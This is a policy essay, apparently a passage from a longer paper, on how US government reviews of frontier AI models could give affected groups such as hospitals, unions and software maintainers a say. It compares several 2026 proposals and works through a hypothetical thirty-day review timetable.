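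The policy consultant De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review some models and keep some technical details classified. Her objection is to secret rules. She proposes judging the federal framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions:

1. What makes a model subject to review?
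2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it believes a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

Every review would end with written reasons for one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. The public would get prompt notice of any restriction and annual figures on the number, length and results of reviews. De Mooy estimates that about 100 organisations now have early access.

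Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to President Trump in May, before he signed the executive order. The group recommended a public catalogue of testing methods and findings, annual public reports, and audits by the Government Accountability Office. It also wanted academics and independent research organisations to advise the government alongside experts from the companies.

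| Plan | What the public would get | Power to stop a release | Role for affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI's findings and the developer's response | None | None |
| Anthropic | System cards, risk reports and evaluators' reviews | Several options, possibly through a court | Civil society could comment on which developers the rules cover |
| De Mooy | Annual figures, and notice of restrictions with reasons | Restriction under a named legal power | None in individual reviews |
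| Khan | Comparable reports, with an adjudicator for disputed redactions | An extension if CAISI misses its deadline | Public comment on changes to binding rules |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | A catalogue of methods and findings, and annual reports | Loss of federal contracts | None, though independent researchers would advise |

The last column contains two opportunities to comment on general rules and none to comment on a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's law as a division of labour in which companies disclose evidence about risks and government bodies check it. Most of these plans fit that description fairly well, and under it everyone else can only read the disclosures. Unions and consumer groups have had to respond from outside the formal process. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*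 (2026) mentions both in its account of the reaction to a 269-page House draft that would require twice-yearly audits of the largest developers.

### A trigger based on effects

Any review needs a rule for which models it covers. A common one counts the floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, while the House draft uses 10²⁶, ten times as many. Developers can work out the number before training starts. But as De Mooy points out, they can also keep it just under the threshold, or add abilities later through further training that needs little computing power.

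Anthropic would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. Americans for Responsible Innovation would use only financial thresholds, covering developers that spend $100 million a year on computing for frontier training or earn $500 million a year from AI. It cites Ball (2025), who, together with Ketan Ramakrishnan, argued for regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses. None of these thresholds shows which people a model might affect.

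French courts have considered whether a tool could affect how people work, and works councils have often used managers' statements to show that it could. AI developers make similar statements. If a company tells investors that its new model can do a junior accountant's job, accountants have evidence that the model may affect them, regardless of how much computation was used to train it.

These duties are hard to apply to frontier models because most uses are unknown at release. The works council at CS Group knew that managers would use the new software in annual reviews, but a model's developer may not know that a call centre will use it to score voices. If the law required a list of every possible effect, the list would be too long to help anyone. A vague test would also make it hard for developers to tell in advance whether the rules applied to them.

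It would be better to divide the duty between the developer and the organisation that adopts the model for a particular job. Compute or spending would serve as a first screen, and the developer would then test for dangerous abilities and describe the uses it promotes or has already seen among its customers. The adopting organisation would disclose the rest. At the call centre, managers know how scores will affect bonuses, while the developer may know how well the model understands different accents. The developer should have to pass such results to its customers. Otherwise, the call centre could truthfully tell its workers that it doesn't know how well the model understands them. De Mooy supports a similar division for systems in which several models work together, and wants to hold both whoever trained the models and whoever assembles and deploys the system accountable.

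Frequent updates make it harder to decide when a developer must evaluate a model again or disclose more about it. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, and Anthropic would require a new system card only after a material change. Suppose a developer releases ten updates, each 4% better than the last at a dangerous task. Each update might be too small to count as material, but together they make the model 48% better. Environmental law addresses a similar problem by requiring agencies to study cumulative effects. Officials could compare each update with the last fully reviewed version instead of the previous update. Anthropic's six-monthly reports would also reveal the change, though possibly months late.

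### Alternatives to immediate release

The duty in US environmental law to consider alternatives, including doing nothing, would probably be the easiest to transfer because the options are few and familiar, yet none of the plans includes it. A developer can release a model to everyone, start with selected organisations, restrict a dangerous ability, wait for better safeguards, or not release the model at all. It can also keep the model on its own servers or let people download it. De Mooy's five outcomes cover some of the same choices, but the government would choose among them after a review, whereas a statement of alternatives would show what the developer had considered before the review.

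The effects of doing nothing are harder to assess for a model than for a ski resort. If one company waits, a competitor may release something similar a month later, giving criminals the same ability anyway. A developer could use this argument against any delay, but if it had to make the argument in writing, it would have to explain how far behind its competitors are and how it knows. A hospital association might accept an estimate of three months and reply that its members need those three months to secure their systems.

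Objectors would also have to consider the drawbacks of waiting. For example, a hospital cannot use the model to look for the hospital's own weaknesses until it has access. Companies will be reluctant to reveal their plans to competitors, but they could publicly explain why they rejected staged access without giving launch dates or product details.

### A fixed comment period

The EU gives the public at least 30 days to comment on an environmental report. A comment period of the same length for a frontier model could run while the government tests the model, without lengthening the schedule. But people would have little to comment on, because the tests would be unfinished and some results would be too dangerous to publish. A developer that released a new version every month would also always have a comment period open.

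Public comment on the rules avoids most of these problems. US agencies generally have to publish a draft of new binding rules, invite comments and give reasons for the final version. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint omits this process, even though it proposes that institutions keep updating their standards. The public can discuss a testing method without learning about an unfixed flaw, and one method may apply to dozens of models. A union could argue once that developers should test how models handle accents, instead of raising the point at every release.

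That would not help people who object to one specific model. For them, a comment period before major releases makes sense, while the six-monthly reports can cover minor updates. They could base their comments on the public summary and the statement of alternatives, which is less than a resident gets from an environmental report but more than anyone gets now. A firm closing date would address the fear of delays like those in US environmental reviews.

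### Experts and three tiers of access

In Germany, the employer pays for the works council's expert on AI. Frontier developers could likewise pay for an expert, but the people affected by a model have no council to choose one. There may be millions of them in dozens of countries, and most will not know before the release that the model will affect them, so they can't elect representatives in thirty days.

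Existing organisations such as hospital associations, trade unions, disability groups and the foundations that support free software could represent some of them. A regulator would have to decide which organisations to accredit, and some people would still have nobody to represent them. The government could appoint a public advocate for those people, as many US states do for customers when an electricity company wants to raise its prices. Anthropic suggests a common industry fund to keep evaluators independent of any one developer, and the same fund could pay these experts.

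The experts would also need access to evidence that developers cannot safely publish. Three tiers of access would deal with much of this problem.

| Tier | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | Main abilities and limits, general test results, safeguards, alternatives, and a note of what the developer has removed and why |
| Confidential file | Accredited experts acting for affected groups | Detailed results and error rates, the reasoning behind the risk assessment, and trade secrets that bear on it |
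| Full evidence | Government testers and independent evaluators | The model itself, the test questions, unfixed software flaws and the complete reports |

Developers already use parts of this arrangement. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers redactions and external reviewers' access. None of the plans includes the middle tier. An evaluator assessing the risk of a biological attack has no particular reason to check whether a model gives worse answers to people who write in poor English, but an expert working for a migrants' organisation would have one.

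Sharing information with more readers raises the risk of leaks, and a criminal would pay well for an unknown flaw in hospital software. Details of such flaws should therefore go only to the top tier and the people who have to fix them. Experts in the middle tier also cannot show their evidence to the people they represent, because it is confidential. Anthropic would forbid evaluators to disclose confidential details but otherwise leave them largely free to publish their concerns. Under the same rule, a union's expert could announce that the developer had never tested the model on accents, or that the public summary made the error rate look better than it was.

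A developer that controlled the tiers could move anything embarrassing into the most restricted one. The evaluator in Anthropic's plan could criticise this publicly but not reverse it, so Khan's adjudicator is the stronger safeguard.

Few people outside the companies are qualified to do this work. Khan thinks the government could do the assessments itself instead of building a private industry for them, since there are only about five frontier developers. That would make the testing more independent of the developers, but affected groups would still need somebody to argue for them.

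### Written answers to objections

OpenAI already accepts part of this duty, since a developer would have to publish its response to CAISI's findings. Lawmakers could extend the duty to objections from accredited groups without changing much else. Answering the general public would be harder, because a well-known model might attract a hundred thousand comments, many of them written by AI. A developer could group similar comments and answer each group once, and reply to each accredited expert individually. If an honest answer would expose a weakness, the developer could send the experts the details in confidence and publish only what it had decided to change.

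An AI company might also give answers as empty as the water promises for the Iver data centre, such as a reply that it takes hospital security very seriously. To give a useful answer, the company has to accept a change and give a date, or refuse it and give a reason. Any promise should then become a condition of the release, which would fit De Mooy's second outcome. Otherwise, an objector might have to rely on rules against misleading statements. Anthropic would apply those rules to claims about safety frameworks, evaluations and required disclosures, but not to every promise a company makes.

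### A power to pause

Support for giving officials some power to stop or slow AI grew during 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that became necessary. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws.

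A French works council can go to court itself, and it only has to show that the employer skipped a required step. Anthropic's plan includes a similar ground, which would let the agency act when a developer had not published the required documents. If accredited groups could bring that complaint to a court, the French remedy would carry over with few changes. The judge would check whether the developer had published a summary, considered alternatives and answered objections, because few judges could decide in a week whether a frontier model was safe.

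There are good arguments against any such power. A government could use it to favour friendly companies, and a competitor could secretly pay for an objection. A power to block releases might also face a challenge under the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Even Khan, who thinks OpenAI's plan is too weak, considers it legitimate to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its release. A short pause that only a court can order, and only for missing steps, would carry less risk of abuse than a general veto. It would also achieve less, because a developer that had completed every step could still release a dangerous model.

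A model also cannot be withdrawn once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models, which De Mooy says lasted nineteen days, was possible because they ran on servers the company controlled. Khan adds that developers can no longer observe incidents involving downloaded models, so a duty to report incidents would miss them.

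The best default when a review runs out of time therefore depends on the kind of release. De Mooy and OpenAI both favour letting the model go ahead. That seems acceptable for a model on the developer's own servers, since officials could restrict it later, though they could not reverse a break-in that had already happened. For a model that people can download, Khan's short extension is safer. Open-source developers could fairly complain that they would wait longer than richer competitors because the government had too few testers, but the government could hire more.

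### A hypothetical thirty-day timetable

In this invented case, a developer has built a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and it plans to offer the model through its own servers. Before release, its tests uncover 60 serious flaws that nobody knew about. Twelve are in programs that hospitals use, and nine are in a free software library with two volunteer maintainers. The affected workers include hospital technicians who will install updates at night, nurses who will use paper records while systems are down, and security testers whose employers may give some of their work to the model.

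The thirty days in this example end with general release. In the executive order, by contrast, they come before trusted partners get access.

| Day | Hospitals | Software maintainers | Affected workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public summary, and a private warning to check which versions of certain programs they run | Full details of the flaws in their own code, with suggested fixes | Public summary, and the name of an expert who will act for them |
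| 2–20 | Fixes as they become ready, and help with installing them | Paid engineers to help write and test fixes | Their expert's conclusions from the confidential file |
| 20 | Last day for objections | Last day for objections | Last day for objections |
| 26 | Written answers | Written answers | Written answers |
| 30 | Release, staged access or a pause, with reasons | The same decision, and a list of flaws still open in their code | The same decision, with any conditions |

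The maintainers receive the most dangerous information because they need it to fix flaws, but each sees only the flaws in their own code. Two volunteers are unlikely to repair nine serious flaws in their spare time, so somebody has to pay for help. Anthropic recommends public funding for free software. It also recommends a national system that could handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws as today, more than the present system could manage, with each handled in under seven days.

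Hospitals need to know which programs to update, how urgently, and whom to call if an update fails, but not how an attack would work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) suggests that the federal cybersecurity agency could pay for such precautions during a voluntary testing period, including at local and private organisations. Of the ideas put forward in 2026, this one would probably help hospitals most in practice, though it would not give them a say in the release.

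Suppose that by day 20 the maintainers have fixed 50 of the 60 flaws, but most hospitals have installed only five of the twelve updates they need. Manufacturers have to check the other seven before hospitals can install them on medical equipment. The hospital association objects and asks for six more weeks. On day 26 the developer replies that it will release the model on day 30, but that for the next six weeks only approved security teams will be able to use it to search for flaws. The association can hold the developer to this promise if the promise becomes a condition of the release, and government testers can check that the restriction works.

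The workers gain less. Their expert reads the confidential results and reports publicly that the model matches professional testers on routine checks, which gives the security testers a reason to start negotiating early. But the developer doesn't know whether a hospital plans to cut their jobs or who will cover the extra night shifts. Only the hospital's managers can answer those questions. A French or German works council could question them before the hospital adopted the model, but staff at an American hospital without a union would usually have no such right.

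Because criminals can read the public summary too, the developer would have to leave hospital software out of it until the hospitals had installed the updates. Patients would learn only afterwards that their records had been at risk. If the developer had planned to let people download the model's weights, it could not have offered the hospitals 42 days of restricted use after release, because users could remove the restriction. The association would have had to argue for delaying the release or for not releasing the weights at all.
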